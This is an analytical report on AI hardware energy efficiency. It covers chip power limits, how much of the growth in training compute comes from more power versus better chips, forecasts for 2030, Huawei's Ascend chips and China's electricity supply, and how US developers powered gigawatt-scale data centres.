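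Running chips slower saves energy, but only up to a point. In the Erlangen training test, lowering the H100's power limit from 700 to 400 watts cut the chip's energy per token by about 30%, though matching the original output would have taken 22% more chips. At 200 watts, the energy per token rose again. Slowing H100s past their most efficient setting and buying more of them to compensate would therefore use more energy for the same output. Once chips are running at that setting, only a better chip can further reduce the energy per operation.

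The saving is also smaller for a whole site. An H100's share of the server and network equipment takes about 753 watts on top of the chip's own 700, by the figures Epoch AI uses. The Erlangen researchers added only 25 watts per chip for this. The next table shows how many tokens a site with 1 MW of IT power could produce at three settings, if the other equipment always uses the full 753 watts:

| Limit per H100 | Chips on 1 MW | Tokens per second for the site |
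|---|---|---|
| 300 W | 950 | 1.40 million |
| 500 W | 798 | 1.62 million |
| 700 W | 688 | 1.51 million |

The best of these settings is now 500 watts instead of 300. At 500 watts, the site needs 16% more chips than at full power and produces only 7% more tokens. At 300 watts, it would produce less than at full power despite having 38% more chips. In practice, the other equipment would use a little less power when the chips slow down, so the gain from moderate limits is probably somewhat higher.

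Newer racks should benefit more, because their other equipment takes a smaller share of the power. At full speed, a Vera Rubin rack and its cooling use about 3.5 kW per chip, so 1 MW supports about 285 chips. Nvidia says 1 MW can support 400 with MaxLPS, its software for sharing power among chips. That increase matches Nvidia's projection, in a post about the software, of up to 40% more chips with the same power. Part of the gain comes from smoothing out brief peaks in demand, not from slowing the chips. Nvidia is still testing the system, and 40% more chips would give less than 40% more computation if each runs more slowly.

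The same caution applies to Nvidia's headline specifications. Nvidia describes a 100 MW site with 40,000 Rubin chips and a total rate of 7 × 10²⁰ 8-bit operations a second. This implies 0.14 pJ per operation including cooling, about a quarter of the figure for Colossus 2. But after cooling, 100 MW leaves less than 2.3 kW for each chip and its share of the other equipment in the rack. If the reported chip power is right, the chips probably can't all run at their peak rate at once.

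Whether an operator should run its chips slowly depends on what it is short of, and an operator with plenty of power should run them fast. Lowering an H100 from 700 to 500 watts saves 14% of its electricity but loses 7% of its output. At Colossus 2's prices, electricity is only about 7% of the combined cost of power and equipment, so the saving is about 1% of that cost. *AI Application Benchmarking* makes the same point about expensive chips in general. Lockwood (2026), in *GTC 2026 recap*, likewise objects that Nvidia's preferred measure, revenue per gigawatt, leaves out the cost of equipment, which he puts at roughly $10 billion for a gigawatt of Blackwell chips. At Colossus 2 it was closer to $27 billion.

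With a fixed grid connection and no prospect of more power for several years, the same operator might buy 16% more chips to get 7% more output. Chip designers face this choice before anyone sets a power limit. *Dark Memory and Accelerator-Rich System* (2016) describes it with curves that plot the energy of an operation against the silicon area needed for a given speed. Designers can move along a curve by using more silicon to save energy, or the reverse, and a better design shifts the whole curve. If factories can't make enough chips, it makes sense to get as much speed as possible from each one. If power is scarcer, it makes sense to use more silicon and run it more slowly. Nvidia is preparing for both cases, with a chip whose power it has reportedly raised by 500 watts and software that lets customers run more of those chips below full power.

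## How much of the growth in compute has come from efficiency

Chip makers have cut the energy used per operation with each new generation, while AI developers have built larger and larger power supplies. EPRI's *Scaling Intelligence* (2025) gives a way to separate the two contributions to training. EPRI is an American non-profit institute for energy research, and it produced the paper with Epoch AI. Their method rearranges the identity that links computation to power, efficiency and time, and assumes that utilisation stays constant:

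**growth in power = growth in training compute ÷ (growth in efficiency × growth in run length)**

Suppose the largest run uses 4 times as much computation as the year before, its chips do 1.4 times as many operations per joule, and it lasts 1.26 times as long. Its power then has to grow by 4 ÷ (1.4 × 1.26), or 2.27 times. The power used by the largest runs actually grew about 2.2 times a year between 2018 and 2025. The table gives the rates for the past and the ones EPRI assumes up to 2030, with the resulting forecast for power in the last row:

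| Growth per year | Past | To 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 4 to 5 times | 3.6 to 4.9 times |
| Energy efficiency of chips | 1.26 to 1.4 times | 1.33 to 1.52 times |
| Run length | 1.26 to 1.5 times | 1.1 to 1.2 times |
| Power | 2.2 times | 2.2 to 2.9 times |

The higher of the two past efficiency rates comes from nine widely used AI chips, and the lower one from 47 chips sold between 2010 and 2023. The larger set is statistically more reliable, but it includes many chips that no leading developer would train on. Data from newer chips doesn't resolve which rate is the better guide. Nvidia's B200 is about 62% more efficient than the H100, which came out two years earlier, a gain of 27% a year. Google's sixth-generation chip is 67% more efficient than its predecessor, which came out little more than a year earlier.

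GPT-4 and Grok 3 illustrate the method. OpenAI trained GPT-4 on a cluster drawing about 22 MW, reportedly for 90 to 100 days. Two years later, xAI trained Grok 3 on about 150 MW for perhaps 120 days, using roughly 20 times as much computation. Power rose 6.8-fold and training time about 1.3-fold, which together account for a factor of 8.6. The remaining factor of 2.3 has to come from more efficient chips and better use of them. That is about 1.5 times a year, slightly above the usual range, but every input is an estimate, and errors in any of them affect this figure.

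### Dividing the growth into shares

Because growth factors multiply, the easiest way to calculate each one's share of the total is to count doublings (base-2 logarithms), which add up. Power growing 2.2 times a year doubles 1.14 times a year. Efficiency growing 1.4 times a year doubles 0.49 times, and so does run length if it grows at the same rate. The total is about 2.1 doublings a year, of which power accounts for 54%, efficiency 23% and run length 23%.

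Epoch AI has published a breakdown of this kind, but it counts chips instead of watts. The shares below are a new calculation from the growth rates above, with power at 2.2 times a year and efficiency at 1.4:

| Growth in run length | Implied growth in compute | Share from power | Share from efficiency | Share from run length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.26 times | 3.9 times | 58% | 25% | 17% |
| 1.4 times | 4.3 times | 54% | 23% | 23% |
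| 1.5 times | 4.6 times | 52% | 22% | 26% |

In every row, increased power accounts for over half of the growth and improved efficiency for about a quarter. If efficiency grows at the lower rate of 1.26 times a year and run length grows 1.4 times a year, efficiency's share falls to 17%. Developers have therefore scaled mainly by obtaining more electricity, as people who expect supply to follow demand would predict, but they would have needed considerably more of it without better chips.

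Roughly three-fifths of the recent increase in chip speed in leading AI supercomputers came from efficiency, and the rest came from more power per chip. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) compiled data on about 500 systems and measured trends among those that ranked in the world's top ten when they started up between 2019 and 2025. The number of chips in these systems and the speed of each chip both grew by a factor of 1.6 a year. Efficiency grew by a factor of only 1.34 a year, so system power per chip must have grown by a factor of about 1.2 a year.

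### Comparing the records for compute and power

Data on individual sites provide a more recent check. According to 2026 findings in Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every 7 months and the record for IT power every 10 months. Capacity has therefore grown 3.3-fold a year and power 2.3-fold, which implies that efficiency has grown about 1.4-fold a year, the same rate as for leading chips. Power accounts for 70% of the growth in the compute record and efficiency for 30%. Both shares are higher than in training because longer runs add to training compute but not to a site's capacity.

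The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because Epoch AI estimates most sites' compute by multiplying their power by the efficiency of the chips their owners mostly buy. Dividing compute by power then largely gives back the efficiency that went in. The compute trend also rests on only ten data points, several of them from the same sites. When Epoch varied the data at random to reflect likely errors, growth ranged from 2.3 to 5.1 times a year. An error in a site's power also affects its compute estimate, though, so the ratio of compute to power is probably more reliable than either growth rate alone.

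Estimates from SpaceXAI's two Memphis sites avoid the circularity because the company disclosed their chips. Colossus 1 opened in September 2024 with 100,000 H100s, which would need about 145 MW of IT power at the rating used for Colossus 2. By August 2026, Colossus 2 had 11 times the compute of Colossus 1 on 6.5 times the power. Efficiency therefore improved by a factor of 1.7 in just under two years, or 1.32 per year, and accounted for 22% of the growth in compute.

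Pilz and colleagues found that energy efficiency grew at almost the same rate, 1.34 times a year, with a 90% range of 1.25 to 1.43. Their estimate includes cooling and electrical losses, but these improved so slowly that nearly all the gain came from new chips. A rate between 1.3 and 1.4 times a year fits the evidence best.

### The largest training run in 2030

EPRI forecast the power of future runs by drawing growth rates at random from the ranges in the right-hand column of the first table and combining them many times. The median result was growth of 2.6 times a year, and 80% of the results fell between 2.2 and 2.9. The trend in the largest runs was at about 80 MW at the start of 2025. Five years of growth would bring that to about 4 GW at the lower rate, 9.5 GW at the median rate and 16 GW at the higher rate.

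The forecast growth is faster than earlier growth mainly because EPRI expects run lengths to increase more slowly. If computation keeps growing at its past rate and runs can't get much longer, developers will need bigger clusters to finish on time. EPRI adds that developers might instead accept slower growth in computation, in which case the earlier growth rate of 2.2 would be the better guide.

Pilz and colleagues reach a similar figure by extrapolating the trend in whole systems. They project that the leading system in June 2030 would need 9 GW and have two million chips, with hardware costing $200 billion. Ostrovsky estimates that frontier training will need 10 GW by the end of the decade. All these estimates draw on Epoch's data, so their agreement adds little confidence. They also don't show that anyone will be able to get the electricity. EPRI did not model limits on supply and says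 it is unclear whether 10 GW runs will be feasible by 2030, even if developers spread them over several sites.

A site's power capacity is a poor measure of how much power a single training run there uses, so the gigawatt sites of 2026 don't by themselves show that the forecast is too low. Pilz and colleagues found that the largest company-owned systems were consistently about ten times as fast as the largest known training runs required. The remaining capacity was available for experiments, smaller models and serving users.

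### Five years without efficiency gains

The importance of efficiency is easier to judge by imagining that it had stopped improving at the start of 2025. At 1.4 times a year, five years of progress multiply efficiency by 1.4⁵, or 5.4. Without that progress, the same training run in 2030 would need 5.4 times as much power:

| Forecast for the largest run in 2030 | With efficiency gains | With efficiency frozen |
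|---|---|---|
| Low | 4 GW | 21.5 GW |
| Median | 9.5 GW | 51 GW |
| High | 16 GW | 86 GW |

EPRI expects all the AI data centres in the United States to have a capacity of just over 50 GW in 2030. At the median, a single run on frozen hardware would use all of it. If old chips cost as much per watt as the equipment at Colossus 2, the run's hardware would cost about $1.4 trillion instead of $260 billion.

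The 50 GW estimate is probably too low, which makes the comparison less stark. EPRI assumed that the world had 10 GW of AI capacity in 2025 and that the United States had half of it. Three of its four methods then gave 50 to 70 GW of US capacity in 2030, and the fourth, based on a cautious investment forecast, gave 30 GW. Epoch later estimated from chip sales that the world had 30 GW by the end of 2025, and Ostrovsky now thinks American sites could need 100 GW by the end of the decade. A run with efficiency frozen would need 51 GW, which is still about half of that.

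Freezing efficiency also raises power demand less if efficiency would otherwise have improved more slowly. If it would have improved by a factor of only 1.26 a year, freezing it for five years multiplies the power required by 3.2, to between 13 and 51 GW.

Developers whose chips had stopped improving would do less computation rather than find five times as much electricity. If power and run length kept growing as before, training compute would grow about threefold a year instead of 4.2-fold, and developers would reach the run size planned for 2030 about 18 months late. That would be a substantial error in a forecast, but it would not end scaling. A developer in a close race would probably consider the delay more serious.

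### Narrower numbers and peak rates

The rate of 1.4 times a year is for 16-bit arithmetic, as in Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024), while the site records use 8-bit rates. Training compute totals usually count operations of any bit width equally, so switching from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers can look like a doubling of efficiency.

EPRI's high rate of 1.52 times a year includes a switch to lower-precision numbers. It combines 1.33-fold annual growth from better chips with one extra doubling from the switch, spread over five years. On a logarithmic scale, the switch accounts for about a third of the high rate. Developers can't repeat it often, because there are only so many bits to remove. EPRI also doubts that they will get the full doubling, since training at low precision may work less well or use the chips less fully.

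All these trends also use peak rates, while large training runs typically achieve 30 to 40% of the peak. If that share changed over time, real efficiency would grow faster or slower than peak efficiency. Epoch AI estimated that the share rose by a factor of 1.1 a year, but the estimate used only 22 models and its uncertainty range included no change. Larger clusters could lower the share, because more chips have to wait for each other.

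Useful output from running trained models is already growing much faster than peak compute. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the capacity to serve AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold, so each unit of peak compute delivered about 1.8 times as much of this work as a year earlier. A decomposition based on chip specifications misses such gains.

### When runs stop getting longer

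Longer runs have been a cheap source of growth, because they require no extra chips or power capacity. Runs can't keep getting longer, however, since a developer that waits can start with better chips and software. Suppose two developers want to finish on the same day. The one that starts earlier has more time, and the one that starts later gets more from each day. If progress compounds at a steady rate, the best run length is

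**longest useful run = 1 ÷ ln(yearly growth in software efficiency × yearly growth in compute per dollar)**

where ln is the natural logarithm. Epoch AI puts the two growth rates at 3 and 1.35. One divided by ln(4.05) is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months, which matches Epoch's own result. Its 90% range runs from about 6 to 14 months. The length of frontier runs has grown about 1.4 times a year since 2020, and at that pace it would reach the limit around May 2027, though any date from August 2025 to September 2029 is plausible. The calculation assumes that a developer can't adopt better methods partway through a run. If it can, longer runs make more sense.

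After that, efficiency will supply a larger share of the growth. If power grows 2.2-fold a year and efficiency 1.4-fold, training compute would grow about 3.1-fold a year, and efficiency's share would rise from 23% to 30%. To keep compute growing 4.2-fold a year, developers would have to triple the power they use every year or improve efficiency much faster than they ever have.

Chip supply makes the faster course harder. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, down from roughly 6 in 2023. A run whose speed triples every year therefore takes a growing share of the world's chips. Epoch AI has argued that continued scaling would require the whole buildout to accelerate, when the industry's capital spending is already approaching $1 trillion a year.

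### Why the savings have gone into larger runs

If developers had kept the computation in the largest training runs constant, efficiency growing by a factor of 1.4 a year would have cut the runs' power draw by 29% a year. Instead, their power draw more than doubled each year. When greater efficiency makes something cheaper and people use more of it as a result, economists call this a rebound, and AI training looks like an extreme case.

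Developers have used efficiency gains to train larger models mainly because more computation has reliably produced better ones. A developer whose new chips could repeat last year's run on 71% of the power can instead use the same power as last year for 1.4 times the computation. Repeating the old run would save some electricity, but electricity is a small part of the cost. The larger run may produce a model that customers prefer to a competitor's, and competitors have the same choice.

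Better software has had a similar effect. Researchers have made the training of language models about three times as efficient each year, yet training compute has kept quadrupling. In early 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek drew attention with a model that matched or beat Meta's Llama 3 405B on benchmarks, using about a tenth of the training compute and roughly 3 MW of power. Every large American cloud company still announced a substantial increase in AI investment for that year, though some observers had expected demand for chips to fall. DeepSeek's savings plainly didn't reduce spending, but they may not have caused the increase, since many of the plans must have been made earlier.

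It is harder to say how much of the growth in compute was caused by improvements in power efficiency. EPRI warns that its formula is only an accounting breakdown and that the factors can influence each other. If power is scarce, a more efficient chip lets a developer do more computation with the same amount of power. If something else limits growth, such as the time needed to prepare data and run experiments, a more efficient chip could reduce the power a developer needs. Training compute has grown at a fairly steady rate since 2018 through several changes in technique, which somewhat supports the second possibility. The data can't rule out the first, because efficiency has never stopped improving for long enough to show what developers would do without further gains.

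Spending is a simpler guide to future power use. Compute per watt has improved by about 40% a year and compute per dollar by about 30%, so the power needed per dollar of AI hardware has fallen by only about 7% a year. A company that increases its spending on chips by 40% will need roughly 30% more power for that year's purchases than for the previous year's, even though the newer chips are more efficient.

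## What less efficient chips cost where power is plentiful

American export controls keep Nvidia's best chips out of China, which generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States. Chinese developers therefore do much of their work on domestic chips that use more energy per operation. Huawei, the country's leading designer of AI chips, built its largest systems expecting customers to have power to spare. China comes closer than any other country to testing whether developers can add computing power without much regard for efficiency.

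### Why Huawei's chips use more energy

Export controls keep the most advanced machines for printing circuits away from Chinese factories, so SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, has to print fine patterns in several passes on older machines. According to Epoch AI's 2026 analysis of Huawei's roadmap, SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre. TSMC in Taiwan fits 224 million with the process it uses to make Nvidia's Rubin chips. SMIC's larger transistors take more energy to switch.

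Huawei's main chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, was less energy-efficient than Nvidia's chips even before SMIC took over most of the manufacturing. *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025) reports that TSMC made the vast majority of these chips on an older process, after Huawei bought about $500 million of wafers through another company. *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) lists the 910C at 752 trillion 16-bit operations a second and 700 watts, which is 0.93 picojoules (pJ) per operation. Nvidia's B200, released the same year, uses 0.44 pJ, and its H100, released in 2022, uses 0.71 pJ.

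### CloudMatrix 384

Huawei makes up for weak chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 joins 384 Ascend 910Cs into one system that fills 16 racks, 12 holding 32 chips each and 4 holding network switches. Any chip can send data to any other at about 400 gigabytes a second, a little under half the rate in Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, which fits 72 Blackwell chips into a single rack. Huawei connects the racks with 6,912 optical transceivers. Nvidia announced a similar optical system for 256 H100s in 2022 but, according to Patel and colleagues, never produced it because it cost too much, used too much power and was too unreliable.

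Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force* compares the two systems:

| | GB200 NVL72 | CloudMatrix 384 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 72 | 384 | 5.3 |
| 16-bit operations per second | 1.8 × 10¹⁷ | 3.0 × 10¹⁷ | 1.7 |
| Memory | 13.8 TB | 49.2 TB | 3.6 |
| Memory bandwidth | 576 TB/s | 1,229 TB/s | 2.1 |
| Power | 145 kW | 559 kW | 3.9 |
| Energy per 16-bit operation | 0.81 pJ | 1.86 pJ | 2.3 |

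Patel and colleagues give slightly higher ratios of 4.1 for power and 2.5 for energy per operation. By either set of figures, Huawei's system is faster and has far more memory but needs about four times the power.

If each 910C draws its rated 700 watts, the chips use 269 kW, and ordinary processors, switches, optical links and other equipment use the remaining 290 kW. Even so, most of the difference in efficiency comes from the chips. A 910C on its own uses 2.1 times as much energy per operation as a B200, so linking so many of them adds fairly little to the difference.

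Good software could narrow the gap. Tom's Hardware reports Huawei's claim that CloudMatrix produces more text per unit of peak compute than Nvidia chips running SGLang, a widely used program for serving models. But to match the GB200 system's energy efficiency, CloudMatrix would need to produce 2.3 times as much text per unit of peak compute as the GB200 does. Training has gone less well. Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek tried to train a model called R2 on Huawei's Ascend chips, could not complete a run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia.

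### Horinger and Colossus 2

Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest AI data centres in China. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) used satellite images to estimate the campus's power from how much heat its cooling equipment could remove. Coloured "ghosts" around some cooling fans in the images showed that the blades were turning and the buildings were in use. The paper then assumed that Huawei had filled each building with the chips it was selling about four months before the building opened, which gave an estimate of about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs.

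The table compares the site with Colossus 2 as of August 2026 and with a campus at Ulanqab, also in Inner Mongolia, that ByteDance may be using. The figures for the Chinese sites come from Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* and *VNET Bayin Ulanqab*.

| Site | Compute | IT power | Power per H100e | Capital cost | Cost per H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | 1,112,000 H100e | 946 MW | 0.85 kW | $35.8 billion | $32,000 |
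| Horinger | 81,000 H100e | 170 MW | 2.1 kW | $6.4 billion | $79,000 |
| Ulanqab | 123,000 H100e | 221 MW | 1.8 kW | $8.4 billion | $68,000 |

Horinger uses 18% of the power of Colossus 2 for 7% of the compute, or about 2.5 times as much power for the same compute. Its total compute is very uncertain, with Cottier and Bye's 90% range running from 36,000 to 141,000 H100e, or 3 to 13% of Colossus 2. The power needed per H100e is less uncertain, but the estimate mostly reflects Epoch's assumptions about the chips, since nobody outside Huawei has counted them. As a check, CloudMatrix's specifications work out to 1.8 kW per H100e, so 2.1 to 2.5 times as much power looks about right.

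Epoch's cost estimates are weaker evidence. They come to about $38 million per megawatt at all three sites, including for projected expansions, so Epoch apparently applied the same price per megawatt everywhere. If so, Horinger looks 2.5 times as expensive per H100e only because it uses 2.5 times as much power per H100e. Chip prices are a better guide. On Blablová and Rahman's figures, some of which are estimates, a dollar spent on B200s buys 2.2 times as much 16-bit computing speed as a dollar spent on 910Cs.

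For newer chips, the extra cost depends on the workload. Assuming prices of $40,000 for Nvidia's B300 and $20,000 for Huawei's Ascend 950DT, Epoch AI calculates that the B300 offers 3.4 times as much 4-bit computation per dollar. The two chips offer the same memory bandwidth per dollar, so Huawei's may cost no more for workloads limited by bandwidth.

Epoch's rating of the 910C at 0.76 H100e also overstates its performance on 8-bit work, because it compares the two chips' 16-bit rates. Switching a model from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers would make it run about twice as fast on an H100 but no faster on a 910C, which has no circuits for 8-bit floating-point numbers. For 8-bit work, Horinger would need about 4.2 kW to match one H100.

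Epoch AI expects Horinger to reach 104,000 H100e on 216 MW in December 2026, and 141,000 H100e on 351 MW in early 2028, when a new building opens. The new building adds 37,000 H100e for 135 MW, or 3.6 kW per H100e. Efficiency appears to get worse because Epoch assumes the building will use the Ascend 950DT, which counts as only 0.5 H100e. For 8-bit work, though, 3.6 kW would be a modest improvement on 4.2 kW. Epoch expects Colossus 2 to have 1.82 million H100e on 1,531 MW by early 2027, a year before the Horinger building opens.

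### Electricity supply and prices in China

China generated 10,600 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, 2.4 times as much as the United States (Yew and Wen, 2026, *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage*). That is an average of about 1,210 GW. China added 543 GW of capacity that year, according to official figures in Energy Connects' *China Ramps Up Energy Boom Flagged by Musk*. The government plans another 1,500 GW by 2030, while Energy Connects reports a forecast of more than 3,400 GW over five years.

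Capacity overstates the gain in supply, because two-thirds of the planned growth is renewable and solar panels produce well below their rated output on average. Forecasts of consumption are a better guide. The Daily Star reports that the research firm Bernstein expects China to use 13,500 terawatt-hours a year by 2030. Meeting that demand would require China to add about 66 GW of average output a year, more than four times what the United States added in 2025.

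Bank of America estimates in the same article that industrial electricity costs about 30% less in China than in the United States. Prices vary by region, and AIGazine, an AI news site, gives 9 to 10 cents per kilowatt-hour for coastal Guangdong. Many data centres pay much less. In 2025, after Beijing banned some Nvidia chips, technology companies complained that domestic ones cost more to run. Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia responded by cutting power bills by up to half for large data centres that used Chinese chips, Il Sole 24 Ore reports.

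At Horinger's efficiency and an electricity price 30% lower, the electricity for a given amount of computation costs about 1.7 times as much as at Colossus 2. Halving that lower price makes it slightly cheaper than at Colossus 2. The companies that complained were mostly comparing domestic chips with the H20, which Nvidia had weakened to comply with export rules. TechChannel News' *China cuts data centre energy costs to rev up homegrown chip adoption* cites experts who say Chinese chips use 30 to 50% more power than the H20. Halving the electricity bill more than offsets that difference.

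The subsidy is still small compared with the cost of the hardware. If electricity costs 4.2 cents per kilowatt-hour, 30% below the 6 cents assumed for Colossus 2, halving that price saves Horinger about $390 a year per H100e. By Blablová and Rahman's figures, the chips alone cost around $34,000 per H100e, or $8,500 a year over four years. China's main advantage is therefore that a developer can get several hundred megawatts at all.

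Even that advantage depends on location. Anders Hove of the Oxford Institute for Energy Studies says in Al Jazeera's *China's secret weapon in AI race with US?* that most Chinese data centres are in and around eastern cities that are short of power and restrict new data centres. The provinces largely run their own grids, so wind power in Inner Mongolia is of limited use to Shanghai. In western China, speculative building has left many data centres idle, according to The Strategist's *Abundant electricity isn't enough*.

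Chinese regulators also care about efficiency. Carbon Brief's *How China is managing the rising energy demand from data centres* describes a national target for large data centres of 1.25 watts of total power for each watt used by computing equipment by 2025. Chinese operators accept inefficient chips while trying to save energy elsewhere.

### Memory and chip production

Power doesn't limit Huawei's output. Epoch expects the company to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026. Horinger's present and future buildings imply 1.5 to 1.8 kW per chip. At that rate, and with cooling at the national target, the chips would need about 3 GW, or a quarter of one per cent of China's average electricity output.

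Those chips amount to 880,000 H100e, less than 4% of the 23 million that Epoch expects from Nvidia. To match that total at Horinger's efficiency, Huawei's customers would need about 60 GW including cooling, or 5% of China's average power output. China could probably provide that much power within a few years, but Huawei could not supply enough chips to use it.

The immediate shortage is of high-bandwidth memory. Chinese companies stockpiled about 13 million foreign-made stacks before American controls took effect at the end of 2024, and Epoch expects Huawei to use up its share in 2026. Only about 240,000 of Huawei's 2026 chips will have Chinese-made stacks. Another 750,000 will use slower memory, and the rest will use stockpiled or smuggled stacks.

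Epoch also modelled what Huawei could make using only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, and broke Nvidia's lead into two factors:

| Nvidia's advantage | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable high-bandwidth memory | 73 times | 11 times |
| Compute per gigabyte of memory | 2.7 times | 9 times |
| Total compute | About 200 times | About 100 times |

The first factor is shrinking because Chinese memory makers are expanding quickly, but the second is growing because Nvidia's chips are improving faster than Huawei's. Even if Huawei smuggled ten times as much memory in 2028 as Chinese factories could supply, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) notes that these projections may be somewhat pessimistic, since Huawei showed an accelerated roadmap in September 2026.

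Developers have already planned sites that would take a large part of Huawei's production. TechNode (2026) reports that DeepSeek wants at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs for a site in Inner Mongolia, about half the 950DTs Epoch expects Huawei to make in 2026. The schedule depends on how fast Huawei can make them. Z.ai, another Chinese developer, has finished a 1 GW data centre for domestic chips and switched on part of it, according to Tom's Hardware. If the full gigawatt were for computing equipment, filling the site would take around 670,000 chips like those at Horinger, nearly half of Huawei's output for the year.

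### What abundant power can and cannot replace

Patel and colleagues argue that China is short of silicon but not of power, so it makes sense for Huawei to save silicon by using more power. An American operator with a fixed 170 MW supply could run about 200,000 H100e of Nvidia's chips but only 81,000 H100e of Huawei's, so it might turn down Huawei's chips even if they were free. An operator in Inner Mongolia that can get 420 MW could run 200,000 H100e of Huawei's chips. Lin Boqiang, an energy economist at Xiamen University, describes cheap power as a deliberate way to offset the export controls, according to the state newspaper China Daily (2026).

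But Chinese companies go to great lengths to get Nvidia's chips. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100e smuggled into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Companies want the chips partly for their better software and partly for the computation each one can do. The Council on Foreign Relations calculates that if the United States exported three million Nvidia H200s to China in 2026, they would provide more computing power than China could produce itself until at least 2028.

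Manufacturing processes that pack transistors more densely make chips both faster and more energy-efficient. Nvidia's B300 does 6.75 times as many 4-bit operations per second as an Ascend 950, with roughly twice the silicon area. It therefore does about 3.2 times as many per square millimetre, partly because its transistors are denser and partly because of its circuit design and clock speed.

Huawei has also had to use smaller pieces of silicon, because a larger one is more likely to contain a defect. The usual approximation is

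**share of working dies = e^(−defects per mm² × area in mm²)**

where a die is a single piece of silicon. Epoch gives the example of a process in which 70% of phone chips measuring 137 mm² work. On the same process, 18% of dies the size of the 910C's (665 mm²) would work, compared with 35% of dies the size of the 950's (400 mm²). Huawei probably accepted less computation per chip to get more working dies.

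China's experience therefore can't show how much efficiency alone matters, because export controls make Huawei's chips less efficient, more expensive and scarcer at the same time. If Huawei's current chips used 2.5 times less energy but ran no faster, China would save electricity but gain little computing power. If Huawei could make 2.5 times as many chips at their current efficiency, computing power from domestic chips would grow 2.5 times as fast. For now, Chinese developers would gain much more from extra chips than from lower energy use, but factories that could make faster chips would also make them more efficient.

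Huawei hopes to get around this with LogicFolding, which stacks layers of processor circuits on top of each other. It plans to use the technique in an Ascend chip in 2030, and by 2031 it aims to match the density of a far more advanced process without smaller transistors. Epoch expects such a chip to remain less power-efficient than a flat one of the same density. Stacking also concentrates heat, and an Ascend draws hundreds of watts, while the phone chips Huawei is starting with draw perhaps 10. Cheap electricity won't help cool the stack, so Huawei may have to reduce the energy per operation before it can run a stacked Ascend at full speed.

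## How developers have obtained power, and how fast

American developers can buy the chips that Huawei can't make, so their record of building data centers is a better test of whether electricity limits computing. By November 2026, three of their sites each had about a gigawatt of IT power. Amazon connected New Carlisle to the grid, xAI (now SpaceXAI) ran Colossus 2 entirely on its own gas turbines, and OpenAI's partners at Abilene used both.

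### Three sites of about a gigawatt

The table combines Epoch AI's capacity ranking of 6 November with the building histories in its *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* and *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* and on its Colossus 2 page. Months are counted from the start of land clearing.

| Site | Land clearing | First capacity | Capacity in the November ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle | February 2024 | 398 MW after 16 months | 1,037 MW after 32 months |
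| Colossus 2 | February 2025 | 239 MW after 8 months | 946 MW after 16 months |
| Abilene | May 2024 | 103 MW after 16 months | 824 MW after 29 months |

Colossus 2 had a head start because xAI moved into a large existing building and bought a former power plant site nearby. At all three sites, counting from land clearing also leaves out any time the developer spent looking for a place with available power, the wait that most worries supporters of the supply view.

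Most of these dates are estimates. Epoch AI normally assumes that a building starts work 150 days after its roof is finished, or later if the cooling or power equipment isn't in place by then. These estimates can be wrong. In mid-April 2026, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) counted four working buildings at Abilene. Days later Oracle, which owns the chips there, said 200 MW was operational, which is enough for only two buildings. Epoch then moved the other two to late May. Oracle has since confirmed six of the eight buildings. The last 206 MW in the table is Epoch's guess, based on the pace of earlier buildings.

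### How late the sites were

In November 2025 Epoch AI projected when five sites would pass 1 GW of facility power. Epoch now publishes mainly IT power, so the comparison below converts those figures to facility power using Epoch's default overheads.

| Site | Projected date | Outcome | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle | January 2026 | March 2026 | 2 months |
| Colossus 2 | February 2026 | By June 2026 | Up to 4 months |
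| Meta Prometheus | May 2026 | About 810 MW in late November | At least 6 months |
| Abilene | July 2026 | About November 2026 | 4 months |

The fifth was Microsoft's site at Fayetteville, near Atlanta, which Epoch had called borderline. It has about 760 MW and may never have been a gigawatt site. The other four missed dates that were only two to eight months away when Epoch set them, though the companies may have had different dates in mind.

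Wider surveys also pointed to delays. In February, Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) cited an estimate by the research firm Sightline Climate that up to half of the world's data-centre projects due that year could be late. Up to 11 GW of the capacity due in 2026 showed no sign of construction. Data centres typically take 12 to 18 months to build, so most of that 11 GW was probably never going to open in 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction* describes a satellite analysis that found about 40% of sites at risk of delay, some by more than three months, though the companies denied this.

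Electricity was not obviously the cause of delays at the largest sites. Abilene's 1 GW substation looked complete in late July 2026, when workers were still fitting out the last four buildings. At New Carlisle, the two newest buildings had roofs by June but not all their generators and cooling units. Amazon began using the buildings around October, four months later than Epoch AI had expected in June. This evidence is suggestive at best, because a substation that looks finished from above may not be live. But it is consistent with developers choosing sites with good access to power and then having to wait for builders and equipment.

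### Gas turbines on site

xAI was the first to build a very large AI site without waiting for the grid. Utilities had indicated that connecting its first cluster in Memphis, Colossus 1, would take years. It brought in gas generators on trailers instead and, as Ostrovsky notes, had a 140 MW data centre running in 122 days.

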